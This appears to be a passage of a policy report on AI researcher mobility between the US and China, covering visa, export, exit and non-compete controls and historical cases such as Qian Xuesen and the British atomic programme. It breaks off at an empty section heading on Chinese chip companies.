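In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Johnston and Zegart examined the careers of all 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to V4. They found where 271 of them had worked or studied. More than half of those, 145 people, had only ever been at Chinese institutions, while 80 had been at an American one at some point. Their first study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), found that 63 percent of the DeepSeek authors with American ties had spent just one year in the country. DeepSeek can't have got most of its know-how by hiring from American frontier labs, so moves from those labs probably account for only a small share of its progress.

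Foreign experience seems more common among the most important researchers. Of the 31 who appear on all seven papers, only ten, about a third, are known to have spent their whole careers in China, compared with more than half of the wider group. Researchers with American ties are also the most cited, though citation counts partly reflect the fame of DeepSeek's own papers.

It is also unclear whether the company is becoming more home-grown. According to the Hoover Institution, 49 of the 201 researchers with known careers in the first study (24 percent) had held an American research post. The share was 30 percent in the update, but Johnston and Zegart had changed their rules for whom to include, so the rise may not be real.

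Hoover found that 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, whereas only 10 percent of Sheehan and Zhuang's researchers went back. The figures differ because the studies start with different groups of researchers. Anyone who writes a paper for DeepSeek is likely to live in China, and a Chinese researcher who has spent a decade at Google will never appear in DeepSeek's author lists. The Hoover figure therefore doesn't measure how likely a Chinese researcher in California is to return to China.

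#### A few people may teach many

Counting the researchers who move also misses what returnees pass on to colleagues. The best evidence of this comes from the natural sciences. A study summarised by Stanford SCCEI followed scientists who published in elite journals between 2003 and 2022, and identified nearly 10,000 who had moved to China from abroad, more than half of them from the United States. To separate the effect of working with a returnee from that of having international contacts, the researchers looked at scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors. After such a scientist first wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of their work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent in the same year and by about 15 percent three years later.

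Colleagues who never worked with a returnee also seemed to benefit. At a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with a 17 percent rise in the quality of these colleagues' research. This result is a correlation, and good institutions may attract both returnees and better local staff, although the researchers tried to control for this.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to an AI lab. The gains were mostly in chemistry and physics, with little or no comparable effect in the life sciences. Some of them may have come from knowing how to get a paper into a famous journal, which doesn't help train a model. But nearly one in three DeepSeek authors whose career history is known has some American experience, and because frontier labs work in close teams, most of the others probably work near someone who has it.

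Yang Zhilin's career shows how much a single return can matter. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in China and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, then founded Moonshot in China in 2023. He is one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, and in December 2026 his company had the best open-weight model in the world. Counting returnees gives him the same weight as someone who went home and left the field. He returned too early to bring secrets about today's models, so a rule against hiring from frontier labs would not have applied to what he knew.

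### Who gains more from open movement?

Far more AI researchers have moved from China to the United States than have returned. American companies keep recruiting them, including for their most sensitive work. When Meta set up its superintelligence team in 2025, eight of 12 new recruits had graduated from universities in mainland China, according to an article on Magzter. Most had left China years earlier to study or work abroad. Very few of the researchers who move to the United States know how DeepSeek or Alibaba trains its models, and Semafor reports that Beijing now restricts travel by staff who do. American labs lose less from these restrictions than Chinese labs would from a similar American rule, because Chinese labs publish more of their work.

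For each Chinese researcher in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went home, nearly nine stayed in the United States. If all of them would otherwise have worked in Chinese labs, China would gain overall only if the American experience of the one who returned were worth more to it than all the work of the nine who stayed. That is hard to believe of an ordinary graduate, but it might be true of a founder like Yang or someone who knows how to fix the one problem holding a lab back.

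However, China may have lost less than that comparison suggests. Its labs are short of chips and already have plenty of good researchers, so nine more people might have added little to their progress. The same nine can achieve more at an American company with more computing power. Both countries can gain from the same move, because the United States gains useful staff and China gets a few experienced people back.

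Open movement of students and academics still looks better for the United States, because so many of them stay and the rest mostly take home general skills. Limiting it would mostly stop people who would have worked for American labs. Limits on senior lab staff would stop people more useful to Chinese labs. Wu, Yao and Tian brought recent experience of Google and OpenAI to companies that were behind, and no comparable group has brought the secrets of a leading Chinese lab to California. But so few senior staff move that a government would have to identify perhaps a dozen people a year among thousands who do not intend to leave.

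## Which controls on movement exist, and whom do they reach?

American controls mostly limit who may enter the United States, while Chinese controls mostly limit who may leave China. No US rule in regular use would stop an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic from resigning to join a lab in Beijing, even though that engineer could probably teach the lab more than a returning student could.

### Getting into the United States

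Proclamation 10043, which Donald Trump signed in May 2020, bars some Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. It applies to those who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. The State Department has not published a list of these organisations, so applicants may not learn that their university counts until a consular officer turns them down. Many of those refused graduated from seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

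The proclamation exempts undergraduates and permanent residents and doesn't cover work visas, so an AI company could still try to hire someone who can't enter the country for a doctorate. The ban keeps some young researchers from learning at American universities but leaves them free to join Chinese labs. It applies until a president ends it, and Joe Biden left it in place.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much wider policy. The United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students who had ties to the Communist Party or studied critical fields, and would check new applicants more strictly. Within weeks, Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. Rubio's announcement described how the State Department meant to use its existing powers and created no new rule, so Trump's friendlier remarks give a Chinese doctoral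 student in AI no legal protection.

Revoking a visa can also help Chinese labs, because a student who loses one near the end of a doctorate takes several years of American training home.

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for people outside the country. Immigration officials later explained that employers don't have to pay when someone already in the United States switches from a student visa, which is the usual route for Chinese graduates of American universities. So the fee falls on employers who hire directly from Beijing or London. It will matter little to a lab that offers researchers millions of dollars, but it might matter to a university or a small start-up.

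A federal judge upheld the fee in December 2025. Trump set it to lapse after 12 months, so it is still in force after September 21, 2026 only if he renewed it. Either way, it affects only people coming to the United States.

### What foreign staff may learn at an American lab

Export law can keep know-how from foreign researchers who are already in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that if a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian therefore counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to US citizens or green card holders, wherever they were born.

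Under the deemed-export rule, a conversation can count as a release of technology, so in principle the rule could cover know-how that nobody has written down. But it covers little AI research, because a company needs a licence only for technology that the Commerce Department has specifically restricted. No entry on the department's control list covers the general methods for training language models. Published information and most basic research at universities are exempt. Even the controls on technology for advanced AI chips, which the department first issued in 2022, exempt deemed exports.

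In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models. Harvard Law Review describes that rule as rescinded in May 2025, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, a Chinese citizen can normally help train a frontier model at an American lab without an export licence. A control on weights would also do little to restrict know-how, because what researchers carry in their heads can't include billions of parameters.

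#### The June 2026 order

For a little over two weeks in June 2026, the US government did restrict which models a lab's foreign staff could use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12, three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, says he ordered the company to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, and that his wording included deemed exports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Chinese staff with green cards should have been exempt, because export law does not count them as foreign persons.

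Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Neither concern was about researchers taking training methods home. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

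The order ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for approved organisations and their foreign staff. He left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The licence requirement therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign staff for 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

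The order's legal basis was weak. In three earlier opinions cited by Mayer Brown, Commerce had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review adds that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code, and so has probably not received any technology. But giving employees direct access to the weights probably does count as a release.

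Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the Commerce Department had skipped a required review by other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no such review and the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). A customer with employees in Canada had also sued a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

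The order limited the use of finished models and did not stop anyone from resigning. A Chinese engineer could have left Anthropic that week and flown to Beijing with everything they knew about how the company trained Fable 5. But Lutnick had cut off a lab's foreign staff overnight with one letter. A similar letter about training code would come closer to controlling know-how, and it might be easier to defend in court because the deemed export rule explicitly names source code. Such a letter would also shut many of the lab's researchers out of their work.

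### What labs can do themselves

The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other companies had stepped up their screening of staff and recruits because they feared Chinese espionage. Screening might uncover a secret second job like the ones Linwei Ding had while he worked at Google, but it can't identify an honest employee who will want to move home in three years. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, so a lab can't just refuse to hire anyone from China.

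Labs can also limit how much each employee learns. The same newspaper reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss it in shared office space only with colleagues cleared for the project. An engineer who works under such rules leaves with less to tell a new employer. Other precautions protect files but not what employees remember. Anthropic, for instance, makes its weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

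#### Why California matters

A lab could use non-compete agreements to keep departing staff from joining a rival until their knowledge is out of date. Google DeepMind does this in Britain, with agreements of up to 12 months. Courts in California won't enforce such agreements. Since 1872, state law has generally voided contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, and a law in force since 2024 applies this even to agreements signed in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court struck down the ban and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025, so the rules still differ between states.

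OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where an engineer can leave one lab and start at a competitor within days. A lab can ask for several months' notice and offer shares that employees lose if they leave early, but it generally can't force anyone to stay out of the industry. California law applies the same rules whether the new employer is Meta or Tencent.

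Even a fairly short non-compete could make a difference. In the earlier example, an engineer who had worked on an unreleased American model gave a Chinese lab a five-month advantage. A six-month wait would remove most or all of that advantage, although the engineer's judgment would still be useful. But a non-compete would be hard to enforce against someone who already lived in Beijing, even if California allowed it.

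Chinese law allows non-competes, which can keep senior and technical staff from joining a rival for up to two years if their employer pays them during that time. A DeepSeek engineer with such a contract may be less free to join Alibaba than an OpenAI engineer is. These agreements don't stop all movement, given that about 30 people went from ByteDance's model team to Tencent within a year.

### What Beijing has published

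The State Council, China's cabinet, published its *Provisions on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) in July, and they took effect on September 15. Article 4 allows officials to ban Chinese citizens from leaving in three situations:

| Reason for the ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Police detained the person for crossing the border illegally or getting travel documents by fraud | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years |
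| The person broke the law abroad and harmed national security or interests | A central government department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning |
| The person broke rules on export control or technology trade, and may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | The article sets no limit |

The third kind of ban is the most relevant to AI researchers. It requires a breach of the rules, so working on an important model is not enough by itself. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can withhold this information if disclosing it might affect national security. A researcher might therefore learn of a ban only at the airport, and even then might not be told why.

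Article 3 could affect many more people. Travellers must give a true and lawful reason for their trip. Officials checking that reason can ask for documents and electronic data, and can stop anyone who makes a false statement. An engineer who claimed to be going on holiday but had a job interview in California would risk being stopped.

Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write in *841 号令深度解读* that the provisions do not introduce a general requirement to get approval before leaving. The published text therefore still allows most engineers at Chinese labs to travel, but how officials will use it is less certain. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the outside world will know only once there are actual cases (AFP, carried by The New Indian Express).

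Beijing could already impose exit bans before September. A law in force since 2013 lets central government departments impose them on anyone who may endanger national security or interests. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese trade-control body, cites reports that in March 2026 the authorities banned the chief executive of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country. Meta had agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion, and in April Beijing demanded that the companies undo the deal.

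More conduct may soon break China's technology export rules. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The technologies cover large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries opened the proposal to public comment but required exporters to register in the meantime.

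The proposal would still allow a lot of sharing. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would grant automatic licences for new open-source releases and for joint research that uses foreign resources. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models over the internet. But an engineer who explained an unpublished, restricted method to a foreign company might break the rules and then face an exit ban. Xinhua's account does not mention engineers who change jobs, so it is unclear whether officials would treat remembered know-how as an export.

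### What anonymous sources have described

China's strictest controls on AI researchers are instructions that Beijing has not published. Reporters learned about them from people who asked not to be named, so outsiders can't tell exactly whom the controls cover.

The first report came in March 2025, when the Wall Street Journal wrote that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. The same month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. The advice at least formally left the decision to the traveller, but employees without passports could not travel to the United States at all.

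By May 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources, the advice had become a requirement that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek get approval before travelling. China had long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies, as iNews24's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화* (2026) notes. The new requirement treated some employees of private companies the same way.

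On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of that report, adds that the requirement applied even to short trips. Officials had explained the wider restrictions to founders of well-known start-ups and heads of strategically important AI companies, and planned to include more people over time. But the measures did not ban all travel, and it was unclear whether they applied to the families of all restricted staff.

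Controls on families make it harder to use a business trip to leave for good. A founder who gets permission to attend a conference in Singapore is more likely to come back if a spouse and children are still in China. The controls could also affect children who want to study abroad, years before they have any know-how.

Together, these measures can stop a senior researcher at a Chinese lab from joining an American lab or meeting its staff. They don't stop junior engineers whom officials haven't singled out, and Chinese labs can still publish papers and model weights. Chinese researchers abroad can still come home, but if they then rise to an important job, they may need permission to leave again.

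### Resigning with know-how in memory

Suppose a Chinese engineer has trained models at a lab in San Francisco for three years, has a green card and wants to join a company in Shanghai. American visa rules don't restrict departures, and the deemed export rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. Telling colleagues in Shanghai about controlled technology would be an ordinary export and could require a licence, but most training methods aren't controlled. Citizens and permanent residents also need a licence to support Chinese military intelligence or, under a 2022 rule, to help with advanced chipmaking in China, but not simply to train a commercial language model there.

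Trade secret law comes closest to closing this gap. It bars the engineer from revealing or using the lab's secrets, even those held only in memory. But under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. California courts also reject the argument that an employee will inevitably reveal secrets in a similar job elsewhere.

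Courts can restrict a researcher's new job when there is evidence of copied files. In 2025 xAI accused a departing engineer of taking confidential files, and a federal judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI. If a researcher copies nothing, the old employer would have to find out what a Chinese lab was doing and show that it came from a particular secret. General skill and experience belong to the worker, so the law protects a fact, such as which mix of data worked best, much better than it protects an experienced engineer's judgment.

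An old immigration regulation could in theory stop a foreign AI engineer from leaving the United States. It lets officials keep foreigners, including green card holders, from leaving if their departure would harm American interests, for example because they are likely to disclose information about national defence. It does not cover citizens. The government would have to argue that a company's training methods were defence information, and it is not known to have used the regulation against an AI researcher.

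Wu Yonghui, Yao Shunyu and Tian Yonglong left jobs at American AI companies for Chinese ones, and there is no public evidence that they broke any law. But someone in Yao's current position at Tencent would probably need official permission to visit former colleagues in California.

The controls affect students, academics and lab staff very differently:

| Control | Students | Academics | Frontier lab staff |
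|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | Keeps out some graduate students | Keeps out some visiting researchers | Does not cover work visas |
| 2025 student visa policy | Could cost them their visas | Little effect | Little effect, except on interns |
| H-1B fee, if still in force | Exempt if they switch visas inside the country | Applies to hires from abroad | Applies to hires from abroad |
| Deemed export rule | Rarely matters, because most university research is exempt | Rarely matters, for the same reason | Covers some chip technology but not general training methods |
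| June 2026 order, now withdrawn | Cost them access to Fable 5, like all its users | Cost them access to Fable 5, like all its users | Required a licence for foreign staff without green cards |
| Labs' vetting and secrecy | Affects interns | Affects those who also work for a lab | Limits what they learn but not where they go |
| American non-compete agreements | No effect | Little effect | Void in California |
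| Published Chinese exit rules | Apply to those who break technology export rules | Apply to those who break technology export rules | Apply to those who break technology export rules |
| Reported Chinese approval rules | May affect executives' children | Cover some | Cover leading staff and some of their families |

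## What happened when the movement of experts was restricted before?

Most limits on AI researchers are too recent to have had visible results, but governments and scientific bodies have restricted experts before. Five of those cases give some idea of how long such limits can delay a rival.

### Britain after the Atomic Energy Act

About two dozen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Piccolo's *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (2023) names William Penney, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls among those who took part in the American project. In August 1946 the US Atomic Energy Act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information, even with Britain. The two countries then ran separate programmes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*.

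The Act closed American laboratories and documents to the British, but they kept the knowledge they had already gained. Penney later led the design of Britain's bomb. Britain also had scientists on a reactor project in Canada, and in August 1945 the American government had published a general account of how it built the bomb. The UK Defence Journal notes that some exchange on less sensitive subjects continued after the Act. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) therefore describes the British bomb as both an offshoot of the American programme and an independent project.

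The British knew least about production. During the war, the United States had kept them out of the factories that made plutonium, the material they later used in their own bomb. Britain had to build a plutonium industry largely by itself. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* dates the plans for a British weapon to January 1947 and the first test to October 3, 1952.

Nobody knows how much sooner Britain would have had a bomb with American help, but the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, gives a rough limit. It took just under three years from August 1942 to test a bomb. At that speed, Britain would have tested one around the end of 1949, so the Act probably delayed it by less than three years. The delay may have been much shorter, because Britain after the war was far poorer than the United States and would have built its plants more slowly even without the Act. Sir Leonard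 Owen, an engineer on the British programme, called the Act one of the best things that could have happened, because it made the British think for themselves. But he said so after they had succeeded, which may have made the obstacle look smaller.

The United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month after Britain's first atomic test. Britain tested a comparable weapon in November 1957, the year before full cooperation resumed. Its scientists had not helped to build the American hydrogen bomb, yet Britain matched it in five years, compared with about seven for the atomic bomb they had helped to design. By 1957 Britain had its own plutonium plants and weapons laboratory, which probably mattered more than what its scientists remembered from Los Alamos.

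#### The time that Soviet spies saved

The Soviet Union received detailed information about the American bomb but none of the people who had worked on it. Its best source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Fuchs explained how to set off a bomb by squeezing the nuclear material with ordinary explosives, and supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its main dimensions. The historian David Holloway believes stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme months or even years.

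Other estimates are in the same range. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said spies had saved it one or two years at most. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. These are all judgments rather than measurements, and Flerov had a reason to play down the spies' help, since he wanted credit for Soviet physicists. But he argued convincingly that Soviet scientists still had to check everything they were told, and that Soviet industry had to make the explosives, reactors and plutonium.

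| Country | Full-scale effort began | First test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | August 1942 | July 1945 | 2 years 11 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |

If spies saved the Soviet project one or two years, they shortened it by a fifth to a third, since it would otherwise have taken five or six years. That is a lot, but the comparison with Britain suggests that resources mattered more. Britain had people who had helped design the bomb, and still took almost two years longer than the Soviet Union. Stalin gave Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet project, whatever he asked for. The New York Review of Books describes how the Soviet Union got uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and used prisoners to mine more in Central Asia.

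As in Britain's case, a new American rule would come too late to affect what some employees of Chinese AI labs already know from working at leading American companies. But Britain was trying to build a bomb that the Americans had finished in 1945, so its scientists' memories stayed useful for seven years. A Chinese lab gains little from knowing how an American company trained a model as recently as two years ago.

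### Qian Xuesen

The United States first stopped the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen from leaving and then sent him away, so his case is a test of both policies. The Los Angeles Times' *One year ago* (2010) recounts that Qian arrived in 1935 on a scholarship to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took his doctorate at Caltech and helped develop rockets that assist aircraft at take-off. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected he was a Communist, and it stopped him when he then tried to leave for China.

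Officials disagreed about whether to deport Qian Xuesen. According to Seton Hall University, immigration officials wanted to deport him, while most of those who wanted to keep him were in defence and thought he knew too much to be allowed into Communist China. For five years he had to stay in the Los Angeles area, where FBI agents opened his mail and tapped his phone. Caltech reports that the government lifted his travel ban in August 1955 in exchange for American pilots captured in the Korean War, and that he left the next month.

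#### What keeping him achieved

Holding Qian delayed his work in China by five years, but it probably delayed the start of China's missile programme by less, perhaps only a year or two. In 1950 China had hardly any aircraft industry and was about to enter the Korean War, so he would have had little to work with. The programme also relied on Soviet rockets and instructors, which did not arrive until the late 1950s.

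The United States gained little by keeping him. He could no longer do secret work, and spent part of the time writing a textbook on control systems. If an exit control also keeps an expert away from important research, neither country can use that person's skills.

Qian's secrets went out of date while he waited to leave. President Eisenhower approved the exchange on the grounds that later research had overtaken what Qian knew in 1950, according to the essay *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*. Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret*, refutes a later claim by American military intelligence that Qian had taken Titan missile technology to China. The first Titan contract dates from October 1955, after he had left.

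#### What sending him away achieved

Qian was very useful to China even without current secrets. Within a year of his return, he had helped set up the country's missile institute and become its first director, according to UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons war* (2024). Zhou Enlai, China's premier, said the talks with the Americans had been worthwhile for Qian's return alone. Dan Kimball, a senior US Navy official who had tried to keep him, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

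It is hard to say how many years Qian saved China. In November 1960 China launched a copy of a Soviet missile, only a few months after Moscow had withdrawn its advisers. It successfully tested a missile of its own design in 1964 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Soviet hardware and training explain much of the early progress, and Qian was one of many scientists who came back from the West. His case is also famous because his return turned out to matter, so it may not show what usually happens when a country deports an engineer.

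China had no missile programme in 1955, so Qian could still teach it almost everything, even though his knowledge was five years old. Chinese AI labs are only months behind and would learn much less from an expert who was equally out of date. But Qian was also good at building an organisation and training its staff, and he kept that talent through five years away from secret research. Yang Zhilin took a similar talent home from Pittsburgh before founding Moonshot, and revoking a gifted student's visa could send home another such founder.

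### The boycott of German and Austrian scientists

The First World War split Western science into two camps. After the war, scientists from Britain, France, the United States and other Allied countries kept their former enemies out of international associations and most conferences. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured how the split affected research.

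The First World War and the boycott of German scientists that followed cut off much more than the movement of people. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and between 1921 and 1923 it took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Organisers barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half of them in 1925. The boycott officially ended in June 1926. While these restrictions lasted, scientists could still read older work and meet colleagues from neutral countries, and a few, such as Albert Einstein, still received invitations.

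#### How the study worked

The study compared scientists who had relied heavily on leading research from the enemy camp with scientists who had relied on leading research from home, because a simple comparison of research before and after 1914 would mostly show the effects of the war. Before the war, for example, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to the enemy camp, mainly to Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so if the biochemists' output fell further, lost access to German research is a likely reason.

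In simplified form, the study fitted this equation to 8,734 university scientists for each year from 1905 to 1930:

papers = β × (pre-war reliance on the enemy camp's leading research) × (1 after 1914, 0 before) + other factors

The other factors include a constant for each scientist and one for each year, so the estimate does not depend on some people always publishing more or on everyone publishing less in wartime. A negative β means the output of scientists who had relied more on the enemy camp fell more.

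#### What it found

The share of scientists' citations that went to recent enemy research fell by about 85 percent, relative to research from home. Citations to enemy papers from before the war did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the new work rather than unwilling to cite it.

Their own research suffered too. American biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if they had fared as well as the biologists. Italian physicists, among the most dependent on research from the enemy camp, lost an estimated 55 percent of their output compared with a group that had relied only on leading research from home. In the most dependent fields, a scientist's yearly chance of writing a paper that would lead to a Nobel nomination fell from only about one in a thousand to almost zero.

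Losing access to the top 1 percent of papers reduced scientists' output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3 percent. The number of papers published also fell by far more among the most productive scientists than among the others. If AI works the same way, a cut-off would do the most harm to the strongest Chinese labs, which are the ones American officials worry about.

Iaria and colleagues tried to separate the effects of isolation from the other effects of the war. Their results hardly changed when they allowed for deaths and fighting in each country or left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. But they could not rule out every disruption or separate the loss of journals from the loss of personal contact. Journals were arriving much faster by 1921, but the most dependent scientists' output had still not recovered by 1930. This may be because they needed conversations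 as well as papers, or because they had fallen too far behind to catch up.

The study doesn't give a delay in months. If progress had fallen as much as the number of papers, American biochemists would have needed three years to do two years' work. But the number of papers is a poor measure of progress, because someone else may make the same discovery a little later. The biochemists were also on the side that organised the boycott, so the boycott damaged research in the countries that imposed it.

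A visa rule is far milder than the boycott, because American and Chinese researchers who stopped meeting could still read each other's papers on the day they appeared. The boycott is more like leading American labs' current practice of holding back their best methods, which deprives Chinese labs of the most valuable research whether or not their staff can travel.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

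A rule on movement can delay a rival only if it changes where people work. Economists had a rare chance to measure this effect in Michigan. In March 1985 the state's legislature replaced its old antitrust laws and, apparently without noticing, repealed a 1905 ban on non-compete agreements, which allowed employers to enforce them. Lawyers who worked there at the time recalled no debate about the repeal.

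In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) used patents to track the job moves of 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan or in ten states that continued to reject non-competes. To remove nationwide trends, they compared the change in the rate of within-state moves in Michigan with the change in the other states. They also adjusted for booms and slumps in Michigan's car industry.

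The January 2008 draft of "Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment" found that after Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, its inventors outside the car industry became 19.8 percent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The number of moves in Michigan still rose, but more slowly than elsewhere. The effect was larger for specialists, whose likely employers are mostly competitors. Frontier AI researchers are specialists too, so a non-compete might prevent more than a fifth of their moves.

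Other estimates vary widely. A working paper by Jessica Jeffers, summarised in ICLE's *Comments of Scholars of Law & Economics* (2023), found that stricter enforcement reduced departures by 7 to 11 percent in occupations where most workers have degrees. Kate Reinmuth and Emma Rockall found that the share of inventors changing employers was 31 percent lower five years after a state became stricter, according to ProMarket. The studies cover different workers and different changes in the law, so they do not really contradict each other.

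ICLE, a research centre that opposed a national ban on non-competes, doubts that Michigan was a clean experiment. It cites legal scholars who say that Marx and his colleagues misread the law, because states that reject non-competes sometimes enforce agreements made under another state's law. Enforcement in Michigan also changed over time. One local lawyer rated it at one out of ten before the reform, eight just afterwards and four to six later, as judges lost patience with employers. Both problems make the 19.8 percent figure less precise, but neither is evidence that non-competes stopped most people from moving.

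Some inventors left Michigan. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage*, found that after 1985, moves from Michigan to states that did not enforce non-competes became more common, while such moves from the comparison states became less common. Inventors with more influential work were especially likely to leave. Others stayed but changed fields. Mueller estimates that non-competes push 1.5% of inventors a year into jobs at companies with quite different products, where they become less productive.

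The Michigan case helps show that an ordinary legal restriction would prevent only a minority of departures. In the earlier hypothetical example, about 13 Chinese researchers a year left American labs for Chinese companies. A rule as effective as Michigan's would reduce that to ten or 11, and even under the 31 percent estimate, nine would still leave. The case can't be used to estimate how many months a restriction would delay a rival, because no rival country was trying to catch up with Michigan.

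A non-compete might also push some people towards a rival country. An engineer who couldn't move from OpenAI to Google might consider a company in Beijing, where an American court order would be difficult to enforce. Most would probably rather wait a year than move to another continent, so this effect should be much weaker than the one between Michigan and California. China's approval rules don't depend on an employer deciding to sue, as a non-compete does, because officials can stop a traveller at the airport.

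### American staff at Chinese chip plants

From October 12, 2022, the United States required its citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting Chinese plants that made certain kinds of advanced processors and memory. The Commerce Department had announced this rule on October 7 together with tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

#### Who left

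The companies that sell chipmaking machines withdrew their staff fastest. Chip plants rely on these suppliers' engineers to install, adjust and repair the equipment. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that the American suppliers KLA and Lam Research were pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print patterns on chips, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

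Chinese companies also employed Americans directly. The Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many of them had moved to China after careers in Silicon Valley. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory had asked American staff in core technical jobs to leave. The toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop working on research and development.

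But some people chose China over their American status. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC after two decades in Silicon Valley, had been a US citizen, but by 2025 AMEC listed his nationality as Chinese. A rule tied to citizenship stops applying to people who give up their citizenship and live abroad, and it may lead them to commit to the rival permanently.

The US rule also applied only to Americans, so ASML could still send Dutch engineers to China until the Netherlands tightened its own rules. In October 2023 the United States exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, since the equipment controls already covered most of what those companies did. After that, the rule mainly affected Americans who worked for Chinese companies.

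#### What Chinese companies achieved

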